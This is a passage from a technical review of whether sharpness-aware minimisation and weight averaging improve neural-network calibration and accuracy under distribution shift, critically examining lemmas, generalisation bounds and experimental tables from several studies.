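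The lemma as first posted left the gradient norm out of the exponent and required $\tilde p \le e^{-\rho/2}p$. The one-weight model is a counterexample to that version. At $w = 5$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the uphill step moves the weight to 4.95, and the probability falls from 0.99331 to 0.99297. The ratio is 0.99966, but the original lemma required at most 0.975. Including the gradient norm raises the limit to 0.99983, which the ratio satisfies.

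The corrected lemma holds, but it guarantees almost no fall in probability for examples that the network already fits well. These examples matter most, because overconfidence comes from fitting them even more closely. Their gradients are close to zero, so the guaranteed fall is too. In the one-weight model it is 0.02%.

The lemma also holds only if its assumption about the Hessian is true along the whole uphill step. Tan and colleagues checked this assumption on a 56-layer network and found that it held for batches at $\rho = 0.05$. But when a batch shares one perturbation, the lemma applies only to the geometric mean of the probabilities, and the model's confidence on individual examples can increase.

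Their main theorem builds on the lemma:

$$\ell(\tilde w) \;\ge\; \ell(w) - \lambda H(p) + H(\tilde p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p} \ge 1$$

where $\tilde w$ is the perturbed weight vector and $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ is the entropy. SAM minimises the left side. Tan and colleagues infer that it also pushes the right side down, and therefore pushes the entropy $H(p)$ up.

The inequality is true, but it doesn't show that SAM raises entropy. Its right side is never larger than the ordinary loss $\ell(w)$, so the same reasoning would imply that ordinary training raises entropy too. For example, with $p = 0.9$ and $\tilde p = 0.85$, the SAM loss is 0.163, the ordinary loss is 0.105 and the right side is 0.040.

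In the one-weight model, SAM has the opposite effect. It computes the gradient at a smaller margin, where the loss is steeper, so it takes larger steps than gradient descent. After the same long training time, its margin is larger by about $\rho$, which makes the model slightly more confident.

Baek and colleagues found that SAM shrinks the last layer's weights and activations in a deep network, which keeps the logits small. A linear model has no such effect, and the difference probably matters. Small logits would explain lower confidence directly, without an entropy theorem.

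In two experiments, Tan and colleagues increased $\rho$, the size of the weight perturbation in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), from 0.02 to 0.2. The entropy of the predictions kept rising, while the expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 first fell and then rose. The networks probably went from overconfident to underconfident, since ECE includes both kinds of error. If so, $\rho$ works a bit like a temperature set before training, and it can be set too high.

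The other experiment tests a variant called CSAM, which multiplies the loss of any example whose perturbed probability $\tilde p$ exceeds one half by $(1+\tilde p)^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1$, an example with $\tilde p = 0.99$ counts about half as much. CSAM further lowered the ECE of all three ImageNet networks, for example from 1.52% to 1.18% for the residual network. This reweighting limits the influence of confident examples and isn't aimed at flatness.

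### The margin behind both quantities

Calibration error and curvature can also rise and fall together because both depend on the margin. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. If a two-class model predicts a training example's given label with margin $m$, its confidence falls short of 1 by $1/(1+e^m)$, and the curvature of the loss in the logit is that shortfall times the confidence. Both shrink roughly like $e^{-m}$ as $m$ grows.

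For $K$ classes, let $Q$ be the average of $e^{-m}$ over the training set. If every training example has a positive margin, then

$$\frac{1}{K}\,Q \;\le\; \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} \;\le\; (K-1)\,Q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{GN}} \;\le\; 2C^2(K-1)\,Q$$

Here $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and $\lambda_{\mathrm{GN}}$ is the top eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs. As margins grow after a network has fitted its training set, training ECE therefore falls towards zero, and sharpness measured by $\lambda_{\mathrm{GN}}$ also falls as long as $C$ stays moderate.

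Once training accuracy reaches 100%, the only possible calibration error on the training set is underconfidence, so more certainty always reduces training ECE. With two classes and a margin of 2 on every example, training ECE is 0.12, and at a margin of 10 it is 0.00005. In the one-weight example, the same extra certainty raised ECE on new data from about zero to 0.12.

The margins in $Q$ are measured against the training labels, so the theorem also covers a network that has fitted wrong labels. As that network's confidence in the wrong labels approaches 1, its training ECE and the bound on its sharpness both go to zero. Under the curvature bound, low training ECE guarantees low sharpness when $C$ is moderate, but low sharpness doesn't guarantee low ECE.

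Morosini and colleagues prove upper bounds of the same form for any data, including test data, with each margin replaced by the smallest margin within a short distance of the input. These bounds are valid but usually too large to be informative. If one prediction in a thousand is wrong with a margin of −10, it adds $e^{10}/1000 \approx 22$ to $Q$, whereas ECE cannot exceed 1.

### Curvature tracks calibration during some training runs

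Morosini and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with five optimisers and recorded Gauss–Newton sharpness and ECE throughout training. One optimiser, Muon, evens out the size of an update across directions so that steep directions don't dominate. The table gives the correlation between the two measurements over the course of training, averaged over four learning rates.

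| ECE measured on | Gradient descent | SGD | SAM | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Test data | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

A second calibration measure that uses no bins gave similar values, so the pattern isn't an artefact of how ECE sorts predictions.

The correlations on training data are high for every optimiser, but the table doesn't show that, among finished networks, the flatter ones are better calibrated. Both quantities start low, rise as training reaches the edge of stability and fall again once the network fits its data, and any two quantities with that history correlate over time.

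On test data the link disappears for AdamW and Muon. Muon produced very large training margins and a training ECE near zero, but its test ECE stayed high. As in the one-weight example, a network that has become certain everywhere appears perfectly calibrated on examples it has memorised but is overconfident on new ones that it gets wrong.

Morosini and colleagues also asked whether calibration depends on reaching a flat region or on avoiding movement along steep directions during training. SAM kept sharpness lower than gradient descent and SGD did, but its training ECE peaked at about the same level. Muon and BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from each update, had much lower peaks, although neither stayed in especially flat regions. BulkSGD also became unstable when it removed too many directions. The conference abstract of *Too Sharp, Too Sure* calls these comparisons causal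 tests, which is too strong because the optimisers differ in many ways besides how they treat steep directions.

The ranking by ECE changed on test data. In a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps, test ECE was 0.081 with SGD, 0.065 with Muon, 0.061 with AdamW and 0.020 with SAM, which had no special advantage in training ECE. SAM was also the most accurate, at 85% against 75% for SGD, so some of its lower ECE could come from making fewer mistakes in a short run.

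The paper's own remedy targets sensitivity to the inputs rather than flatness in the weights. It adds one penalty when a small adversarial change to an image alters the predicted probabilities, and another when the margin changes steeply with the image. Muon improved most, with test ECE falling from 0.065 to 0.019. SAM's test ECE fell only from 0.020 to 0.017, which is within the variation between runs. This would be expected if SAM already prevents most of the extreme margins that the remedy targets, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

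### Regularised networks are often sharper and better calibrated

In most of their image experiments, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that the flatter of two otherwise matched networks tended to be worse calibrated. We would expect the reverse if flatness caused good calibration. They used ten random seeds, and for each seed every training method started from the same weights and saw the data in the same order, so these don't explain the differences between methods. The table gives averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and lower values of the last two measures mean a flatter network.

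| Training | Test accuracy | ECE | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 18.6% | 58.6% | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 17.4% | 58.6% | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 9.6% | 67.1% | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 7.7% | 68.8% | 2,903 | 3.9 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 1.4% | 71.4% | 4,971 | 5.6 |

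The order is the same in almost every column. The plain networks were the flattest and worst calibrated, and those with augmentation and SAM were the sharpest and best calibrated.

Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that regularised networks are sharper because they learn more complex functions with tighter decision boundaries. The networks' lower certainty is a simpler explanation for much of the difference. In the same set-up, plain training ended with an average training loss of about 0.0001, or a confidence of about 0.9999 on the training images, while networks trained with augmentation and SAM still misclassified about 2% of their training images. Images that a network misclassifies or is unsure about contribute far more curvature than images it is certain about. If the typical confidence $p$ fell from 0.9999 to 0.97, for instance, $p(1-p)$ would rise about 290-fold. For comparison,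 relative flatness rose 144-fold between the first and last rows of the table.

The weights change as well, so this calculation doesn't prove that certainty explains the whole effect. Comparing networks at the same average training confidence would separate the two explanations. Until someone does, the table is good evidence that low measured sharpness doesn't indicate good calibration, but it does little to show that sharpness itself improves calibration.

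The CIFAR-100 comparison with and without weight decay isolates the effect of certainty better than the others, because accuracy barely changed (53.0% without it, 52.1% with it). Weight decay lowered ECE from 22.0% to 9.9%, while relative flatness rose from 32 to 137. The penalty keeps the weights small, which limits the logits and so improved calibration. Adding SAM to weight decay did not improve calibration further (ECE was 10.6%).

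The pattern has exceptions. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAM slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm of a pre-trained network, from 0.48 to 0.43, and lowered ECE from 25.7% to 22.3%, so the flatter network was better calibrated. Augmentation on the same dataset also lowered ECE, to 10.2%, but raised the norm to 25.9. Even within a single dataset, whether flatter networks are better calibrated depends on which networks one compares.

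Varying SAM's perturbation size on CIFAR-10 gave another mixed result:

| $\rho$ | Test accuracy | ECE | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 72.0% | 18.6% | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 17.6% | 22 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 10.8% | 75 |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 2.6% | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 7.9% | 4,156 |

The smallest perturbation gave networks that were a little flatter and a little better calibrated than plain ones. Larger perturbations gave much sharper networks with much better calibration, until ECE rose again, as it did in Tan and colleagues' experiments. SAM seems to improve calibration by keeping the network from becoming certain about its training set, which at large perturbations also keeps it from learning the set. The networks fitted about 93% of their training images at $\rho = 0.25$ but only about 65% at $\rho = 0.5$.

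The same study measured accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over all corruption types and severities in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. SAM alone added 7.4 points on clean images and 7.7 on corrupted ones. Augmentation added more, 16.6 points on clean images and 10.1 on corrupted ones, but less of its gain carried over. The flattest networks again did worst. On TinyImageNet, SAM alone raised accuracy on corrupted images by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, while SAM with weight decay raised it by about 6 points.

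All of these networks were trained with deliberately simple recipes. An accuracy of 72% is far below what the same architecture reaches with standard tuning, so practitioners should expect smaller improvements.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

A low ECE is only part of what a user needs. A model that gives every prediction the same confidence can have an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which predictions to check. Suppose another model makes 100 predictions and gives a confidence of 0.99 to the 80 correct ones and 0.90 to the 20 mistakes. If the two groups fall in separate bins, its ECE is about 0.19, but rejecting every prediction with confidence below 0.95 removes all its errors.

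Failure prediction is the task of spotting errors from low confidence. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular calibration methods make it harder. These methods reduce overconfidence by bringing average confidence in line with accuracy, but this can mix the confidences of right and wrong predictions. With two classes, however, temperature scaling can't change how predictions rank by confidence, because it applies the same increasing function to every confidence.

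Zhu and colleagues argue that flat minima better separate correct from wrong predictions by confidence. Good separation means that correct predictions have large margins, so only a large change turns them into mistakes, and flatness measures how easily a change in the weights does this. They also found that separation can deteriorate as training continues, which flat minima might prevent because they are supposed to limit overfitting. Their method looks for flat minima and aims to reduce the confidence of wrong predictions while keeping that of correct ones. It outperformed the alternatives they tested, including on unbalanced classes and under distribution shift.

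In the one-weight example, multiplying the weight by five made the margins larger and the solution flatter, but confidence became no better at separating correct predictions from mistakes. Flatness can accompany good separation only if training lowers confidence more on mistakes than on correct predictions. SAM may do this, for instance by delaying the fitting of unusual examples, but a low $\lambda_{\max}$ at the end of training doesn't show that SAM has done so.

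Failure prediction is a better test than ECE of whether training for flatness gives users something they can't get more easily, because temperature scaling can correct a model's average confidence but doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

### Few of these networks learned from wrong labels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks trained on standard, mostly correct labels. Networks that fit wrong labels become overconfident because their margin on those labels keeps growing, and a method that improves calibration on clean data won't necessarily prevent this.

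Mason-Williams and colleagues come closest to running the missing experiment. They replaced 20%, 40% and up to 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained ResNet-18 until it fit every training label. The Fisher–Rao norm was 0.03 with the original labels, 108 with 20% random labels and 283 with all labels random. Relative flatness rose only from 34 to 39 to 47 across the same three conditions.

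The two measures disagree because Mason-Williams and colleagues computed sharpness on the correct labels, which the networks had not been trained to fit. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on the gradient of the loss, so it becomes very large when a network is certain of a random label and the loss is computed with the true one. Relative flatness depends on second derivatives of the loss, which for cross-entropy in the last layer depend on the predicted probabilities but not on the label.

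A network that had memorised entirely random labels had a relative flatness only 40% higher than one that learned the correct labels. Except by luck, the first network can't be right on more than about 10% of new images. If it is confident on them, its calibration error is very large, and relative flatness would be a poor indicator of that error. The ECE of these networks would have settled the question, but Mason-Williams and colleagues did not report it.

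*Flatness After All?* (2025) assumes that a model is calibrated in order to link flatness with generalisation, so it doesn't show whether flatter models are better calibrated either. A network that has fit wrong training labels with high confidence violates that assumption on new data.

SAM's effect on calibration under label noise depends on how many wrong labels the network fits. Foret and colleagues trained a network with SAM on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong at random, and it classified 93.4% of clean test images correctly. If that network had learned the share of each label among similar images instead of fitting the individual errors, it would give the correct class a probability of about 0.6. It would then be underconfident by about 33 percentage points, a worse calibration error than any in the tables above, and a temperature below 1 would correct most of it.

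If a model trained with SAM fits the wrong labels, as Luong and colleagues' widened ResNet-18 did on CIFAR-100, it should instead be overconfident, with confidence approaching 1 on many predictions that copy the mistakes. A test of flatness-seeking training on noisy labels therefore has to report whether confidence is above or below accuracy, measured on clean labels at both the best and final epochs.

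## Does training for flatness help under distribution shift?

Flatness-seeking training usually raises accuracy on shifted data, but mostly by no more than a few percentage points, and some of the larger reported gains shrink against a well-tuned baseline. The most successful method averages a network's weights over the course of training, but flatness is probably not the main reason it works. Theory is of little help because the known bounds guarantee nothing when the new data differ a lot from the training data.

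### What the bounds guarantee

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, bound the loss in a new domain $T$ for a network trained on $I$ other domains $D_1, \dots, D_I$. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and one fixed rule gives the correct label in every domain, so the theorem leaves out concept shift. With high probability,

$$L_T(w) < \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) \;+\; \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \mathrm{TV}(D_i, T) \;+\; \text{a sampling term}$$

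The first term is SAM's objective. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event in two domains. It ranges from 0 for identical domains to 1 for domains that do not overlap.

Training for flatness can't change the distance term, which doesn't depend on the weights $w$. The distance is also large for the shifts that people care about. If a classifier can tell images from two domains apart with 95% accuracy, the distance between them is at least $2 \times 0.95 - 1 = 0.9$, and telling photographs from sketches should be easier. Suppose the worst nearby training loss is 0.05 for a flat solution and 0.15 for a sharp one. With a distance of 0.9, the bounds are at least 0.95 and 1.05 for a loss that can't exceed 1, so neither is useful. With a distance of 0.02, they could be as low as 0.07 and 0.17, and flatness would matter. But for real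 networks, the sampling term makes the bounds useless even in this case. It grows with the number of weights, and for a network with 23 million weights and 10,000 images it exceeds 48, even if $\rho$ is a third of the width of the weight space.

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, use a distance that ignores small shifts. They divide the space of possible examples into $K$ cells, such that the loss varies by at most $\varepsilon$ within a cell. If $p_k$ is the share of the $n$ training examples in cell $k$, $q_k$ is the share of an equally large sample of new examples, and $M$ is the largest possible loss, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

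$$L_T(w) \le L(w) + M\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k - q_k| + 2\varepsilon + 3M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

A shift that only moves examples around inside their cells does not increase the distance term. Flatness affects the bound through $\varepsilon$. For a network with a random, fixed first layer and a trained output layer, Zou and colleagues prove that a small relative flatness value keeps the upper limit on $\varepsilon$ small. A flatter model might also allow larger cells for the same $\varepsilon$, so more of the shift would stay within cells. But once the cells are fixed, flatness has no effect on movement between them, and the distance term can reach $2M$ if the new examples fall in cells without training data.

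This bound improves on an older one that grows with the size of the model, but it is still loose. In one experiment, with 500 training points and 1,000 cells, the last term alone is about 5, while the error rate can't exceed 1.

Their ridge regression example shows how flatness and resistance to shift can occur together even when flatness contributes little to that resistance. They trained linear models on 50 examples with a penalty on the squared weights, then rotated the true rule, which changed the correct answers for the same inputs. Larger penalties gave flatter solutions and a smaller rise in test loss.

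A simplified calculation suggests why. Let the true weights have length 1, and let the learned weights point in the same direction with length $c$. After a rotation by an angle $\alpha$, the expected squared error is $1 + c^2 - 2c\cos\alpha$. At 90 degrees, the error is 2 for $c = 1$ and 1.25 for $c = 0.5$. Without rotation, the errors are 0 and 0.25, and the smaller weights have the lower error only beyond about 41 degrees. The penalised model does better under large rotations because it makes smaller predictions, which helps only when the learned rule is badly wrong.

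### Weight averaging on unseen domains

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights that a network passes through late in training. Cha and colleagues' version, SWAD, averages at every step from when the validation loss first stops improving until it has clearly begun to rise. They argue that ordinary training stops near the edge of a low-loss region, while the average lies closer to its centre.

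They tested it on five image collections from DomainBed, a benchmark with a common training procedure. PACS, for example, contains images of the same seven classes in four domains (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). Each network trains on all domains but one and is tested on the one left out. Every network started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains, averaged over the five collections. CORAL uses the domain labels to learn features that vary less between domains.

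| Training | Accuracy on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, published score | 63.3% |
| Ordinary training, re-run by Cha and colleagues | 64.2% |
| SAM | 64.5% |
| CORAL | 64.5% |
| SWA | 65.6% |
| SWAD | 66.9% |
| SAM and SWAD | 65.5% |
| CORAL and SWAD | 67.3% |

The headline gain of 3.6 points is relative to the published score. When Cha and colleagues re-ran ordinary training, they tripled the number of steps on DomainNet, the largest collection, which raised the baseline there from 40.9% to 44.0%. SWAD gains 2.7 points over their re-run. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, later got 64.6% from ordinary training, which would leave SWAD 2.3 points ahead. SWAD also has three additional settings, which Cha and colleagues tuned on validation images from the training domains, but it needs no extra gradient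 computations, so its advantage doesn't come from more computation.

SAM did much worse, although it targets flatness directly. Its lead over the re-run baseline was 0.3 points, and it gained on VLCS (79.4% against 77.3%) but lost on TerraIncognita, a wildlife collection (43.3% against 47.8%). In a separate test on PACS, SAM raised accuracy on the training domains from 96.6% to 97.4%, but on unseen domains only from 85.3% to 85.5%, which was not statistically significant. CutMix, a form of data augmentation that pastes patches of one image into another, added a point on the training domains but lost 1.5 points on the unseen ones.

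Adding SAM made SWAD 1.4 points worse, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the flatness explanation. Cha and colleagues suggest that SAM keeps the weights too similar during training, so averaging them helps less.

SWAD found flatter minima than SAM by Cha and colleagues' measure, the average rise in loss at a fixed distance in random directions. Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, instead used $\lambda_{\max}$ and found SAM flatter than SWA. On a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, $\lambda_{\max}$ was 673 for ordinary training, 265 for SWA, 237 for SAM and 117 for an average of SAM's weights. Averaging SAM's weights also gave the highest accuracy on ordinary test data. So SAM and weight averaging work well together when the test data resemble the training data, but not on DomainBed, and it's hard to see how flatness alone could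 produce both results.

SWAD also helped networks trained on ImageNet without domain labels. Clean accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, rose from 36.7% to 38.8%. The error score on ImageNet-C fell from 57.6 to 55.7.

### SAM and its variants

Schapiro and Zhao tested SAM on a different kind of shift, using small networks trained from scratch on a single domain. Their paper, *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), compares the original SAM and seven variants with Adam, a standard optimiser. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data.

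| Shift | Adam | SAM | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% (FisherSAM) |
| Handwritten digits, brighter pixels | 85.0% | 93.9% | 96.5% (FisherSAM) |
| Forest cover type, sites farther from water | 69.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% (FriendlySAM) |
| School portraits, later years | 86.4% | 87.8% | 90.8% (FriendlySAM) |

FisherSAM scales the perturbation of each weight using an estimate of the Fisher information. FriendlySAM removes the part of the perturbation that batches have in common.

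Schapiro and Zhao report that SAM beats Adam by 4.76% on average and that the strongest variants beat it by 8.01%. These are relative gains, equivalent to 3.4 and 5.4 percentage points. About two thirds of SAM's gain comes from the dataset of brighter digits, and its gain on the other three datasets averages 1.6 points. The 8.01% figure also relies on choosing the best variant separately for each dataset after seeing the results.

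Schapiro and Zhao tuned the SAM methods more than Adam. They tried 5 settings for SAM, 15 for FriendlySAM and 20 for FisherSAM, and reported each method's best score on the shifted data. They ran Adam once, at its default settings, with a learning rate a tenth of the one they used for SAM. All methods trained for the same number of epochs, so SAM also computed twice as many gradients as Adam. Choosing the best of 20 settings inflates the score even if all 20 are equally good. If each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest of 20 is about 1.9 points too high on average. Default Adam is also a weak baseline, since *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2023) reports that Adam is not necessarily the best choice for most domain-generalisation methods and datasets.

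In the same study, unlabelled data improved accuracy far more than SAM did. Schapiro and Zhao gave the networks a series of intermediate datasets, such as digits rotated by steadily larger angles, and trained them on their own predictions at each stage. With Adam, accuracy on the fully rotated digits rose from 25.3% to 93.8%. SAM added another 0.7 points, which was also its average gain across the four datasets. Variants of SAM that need less computation often did worse than Adam.

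Evidence from pretrained models suggests that training for flatness improves accuracy under distribution shift by roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points. *SAMPLe* (2026) applies a SAM-based optimiser to prompt learning, which keeps a vision-language model fixed and trains only a short prompt. This raised average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet from 59.28% to 60.41% for one prompt-learning method and from 59.91% to 60.47% for another.

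Flat-LoRA, which seeks flat regions while fine-tuning a model through small low-rank changes to its weights, gained between 1.38% and 3.56% on corrupted images, with larger gains at higher severity. This pattern could reflect resistance to shift, but it would also appear if the method prevented a fixed share of errors at every severity. For example, removing a tenth of errors adds 1.4 points where the baseline is wrong on 14% of images and 3.6 points where it is wrong on 36%. By comparison, in Mason-Williams and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, SAM added almost the same number of points on clean and corrupted images.

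### Is it flatness or lower variance?

Ramé and colleagues offer a different explanation for the success of weight averaging. If the averaged weights are close together, the averaged network predicts almost the same as an ensemble of the separate networks. The error of an ensemble has a well-known decomposition. For $M$ networks and squared error, the expected error in the new domain is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Bigr] + O(\bar\Delta^2)$$

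Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. Variance measures how much one run's prediction differs from that average, covariance measures how much two runs' predictions deviate from it together, and $\bar\Delta^2$ grows with the distance between the weights being averaged.

Suppose the squared bias is 0.05, the variance 0.20 and the covariance 0.05. A single network has an error of 0.25, and an average of 20 networks has an error of about 0.11. If the runs are more alike, with a covariance of 0.15, the average has an error of about 0.20. If the squared bias is 0.60, averaging still removes the same amount of variance, but most of the error remains.

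Ramé and colleagues connect these terms to kinds of shift. When the inputs change but the labelling rule doesn't, variance grows, because the training data do little to constrain the network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs. When the relation between inputs and labels changes, bias grows, and every training run makes the same mistake. Averaging should therefore help with new styles of image, but not when a feature that predicted the label in training stops doing so. They confirm that it fails on coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time. Their variance formula assumes very wide networks.

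The strongest evidence for this account comes from ordinary ensembles. In Ramé and colleagues' DomainBed runs, a single network reached 64.6% accuracy. Averaging the predictions of 20 networks gave 67.1%, averaging the weights of 20 networks gave 66.8%, and averaging weights along one run gave 66.6%. A prediction ensemble isn't a single point in the loss landscape, and its members don't have to be flat, yet it gains as much as the weight averages do. Flatness may still help, since averaged weights are usually flatter as well, but it isn't needed to explain the result.

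The variance account also fits the findings that SAM did worse than SWAD and that accuracy fell when Cha and colleagues combined them. If SAM makes the weights along a training run more alike, it raises the covariance.

Ramé and colleagues used the idea to build a method that averages the weights of networks from separate training runs. The runs share a pretrained starting point and use similar settings, because otherwise the averaged network can be worse than its members. With 60 runs, the method reached 68.0%, against 66.9% for SWAD. Much of that lead comes from a better way of initialising the final layer, and without it the scores are 67.1% and 66.9%. The 60 runs take a lot of compute, although a normal search over settings would produce many of them anyway.

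### Learning the harder features

SAM may help under shift for a reason unrelated to the minimum it reaches. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label and neglect others that would work as well. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* that SAM counteracts this.

SAM can give hard features a larger share of the learning, as a small example shows. A network computes an easy feature with value 2 and a hard one with value 0.5, and multiplies them by last-layer weights of 1 and 0.5 to get its score for the correct class. The loss depends on the last-layer weights in proportion to the feature values, so SAM's uphill step reduces the easy feature's weight most. With a step of length 0.5, the weights become 0.51 and 0.38. Each feature receives a learning signal proportional to its last-layer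 weight, so the signal falls by nearly half for the easy feature and by only a quarter for the hard one. SAM also evens out the influence of individual examples, as in the linear analysis of label noise by Baek and colleagues.

Springer and colleagues tested this on datasets with two labelled features, such as Waterbirds, where the type of bird usually matches the background. They trained networks with SGD and SAM, tuning both methods, and then retrained only the last layer to recognise one feature, using balanced data in which the two are unrelated. The table gives the error after this retraining.

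| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| Digits paired with CIFAR images | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Digits paired with clothing images | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

SAM did at least as well on every feature. The gain on CelebA's hard feature is clear, but the gains on Waterbirds and the clothing images are within the variation between runs. Because the methods were tuned equally, this comparison is better than most in this area.

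However, the experiment measures something narrower than accuracy under shift. The original classifier may still rely on the background, and the improved features become useful only after someone retrains the last layer on balanced data. The results give no guarantee to a user without such data. The study also doesn't show whether the networks ended at flatter points. Its explanation doesn't depend on this, because the mechanism works through each update, and Springer and colleagues deliberately set the flatness debate aside.

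### Flat on average, sharp in each domain

Flatness might still matter if people have been measuring it on the wrong loss. SAM optimizes for flatness of the loss pooled over all training domains, but Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *DGSAM* that a solution can be flat for the pooled loss and still sharp in every domain.

Suppose that near a solution, a small change $\theta$ in one weight makes the loss in one domain $0.5 + 5\theta$ and the loss in another $0.5 - 5\theta$. The average stays at 0.5, so the pooled loss is flat. But a change of 0.1 doubles the loss in one domain and removes it in the other. Song and colleagues call such solutions "fake flat minima". In a toy problem with two weights, both SGD and SAM ended at a fake flat minimum, although a solution that was flat in both domains existed nearby. On PACS, SAM's solution was flat for the pooled loss but sharp within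 individual domains.

The same problem affects SAM's uphill step. On DomainNet, a step along the pooled gradient raised the loss a lot in some domains and hardly at all in others. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) also find in *Domain-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization Under Domain Shifts* that SAM converges at different rates in different domains, which biases training towards some of them. Song and colleagues take a separate uphill step for each domain in turn and reuse the gradients for the update. With three training domains, this needs four gradient computations per update, compared with six for SAM. They report lower sharpness within each domain and higher accuracy than earlier methods on DomainBed.

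This supports a version of the flatness hypothesis in which the solution has to be flat in each domain separately. It resembles the earlier finding that SAM works better when fewer examples share a perturbation. But the method also weights the domains more equally during training, which could help even without flatness. Flatness in each training domain is also weak evidence that the model will perform well on a new domain unlike any of them.

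Song and colleagues justify using SAM by citing a result that for any two domains and any weights $w$, some change $v$ makes the loss at $w + v$ in the second domain equal the loss at $w$ in the first. The result is true but weak, because it puts no limit on the size of $v$. If $v$ is much longer than SAM's perturbation $\rho$, a low loss within $\rho$ of the solution does not protect against the shift.

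### Language models and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards instead of labels, so training for flatness means looking for a flat region around a maximum of reward. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Lee and Yoon that a flatter maximum makes a policy (the rule the model uses to choose actions) more robust to disturbances in its actions, observed states and rewards. These disturbances are a form of distribution shift because the policy didn't train under them, but they occur around a known task, so the result doesn't cover a move to a new one.

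*Flat-RLVR*, from October 2026, applies SAM to language models after their main training. In the standard method, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks which are correct, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This raises the chance that a single answer is right, but it tends to concentrate probability on solutions the model already favoured, and rare correct solutions disappear. Researchers call this "distribution sharpening", where "sharpening" refers to the model's probabilities, not the loss landscape. Kim and colleagues argue that SAM slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct answers, much as it keeps classifiers from becoming too certain.

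In one experiment, two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights were trained on 7,500 mathematics problems, with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), and tested on five sets of problems. With SAM, the Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy went from 15.6% to 15.2%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%. The Llama model's single-attempt accuracy stayed at 6.5%, and its success within 256 attempts rose from 48.4% to 50.4%. The margins of error were often about as large as these gains, but the direction was the same with two other training algorithms and a larger model.

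SAM adds almost no training time here. Kim and colleagues used it only on every fifth or tenth step, and a SAM step took 0.43% longer than an ordinary one, probably because most of the time goes into writing and checking answers. They also changed the size of the perturbation during training and altered the gradients in another way, so the gains can't be attributed to SAM alone.

These experiments weren't designed to test distribution shift, and Kim and colleagues describe all five test sets as in-domain. For their code-writing experiment, they trained a different model on programming problems and tested it on more of the same kind, which shows that the method works on another subject but not that a trained model performs well on unfamiliar data. The closest thing to a shift is the difference in difficulty between test sets. On the set most like the training problems, SAM didn't improve either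 model's success rate within 256 attempts (72.7% without SAM and 72.5% with it for Qwen, 66.1% and 64.6% for Llama). The gains came mainly from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, where Qwen's score on the 2026 problems rose from 44.4% to 52.2%. That set has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to between two and three more solved.

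## Does measured flatness predict which model copes with shift?

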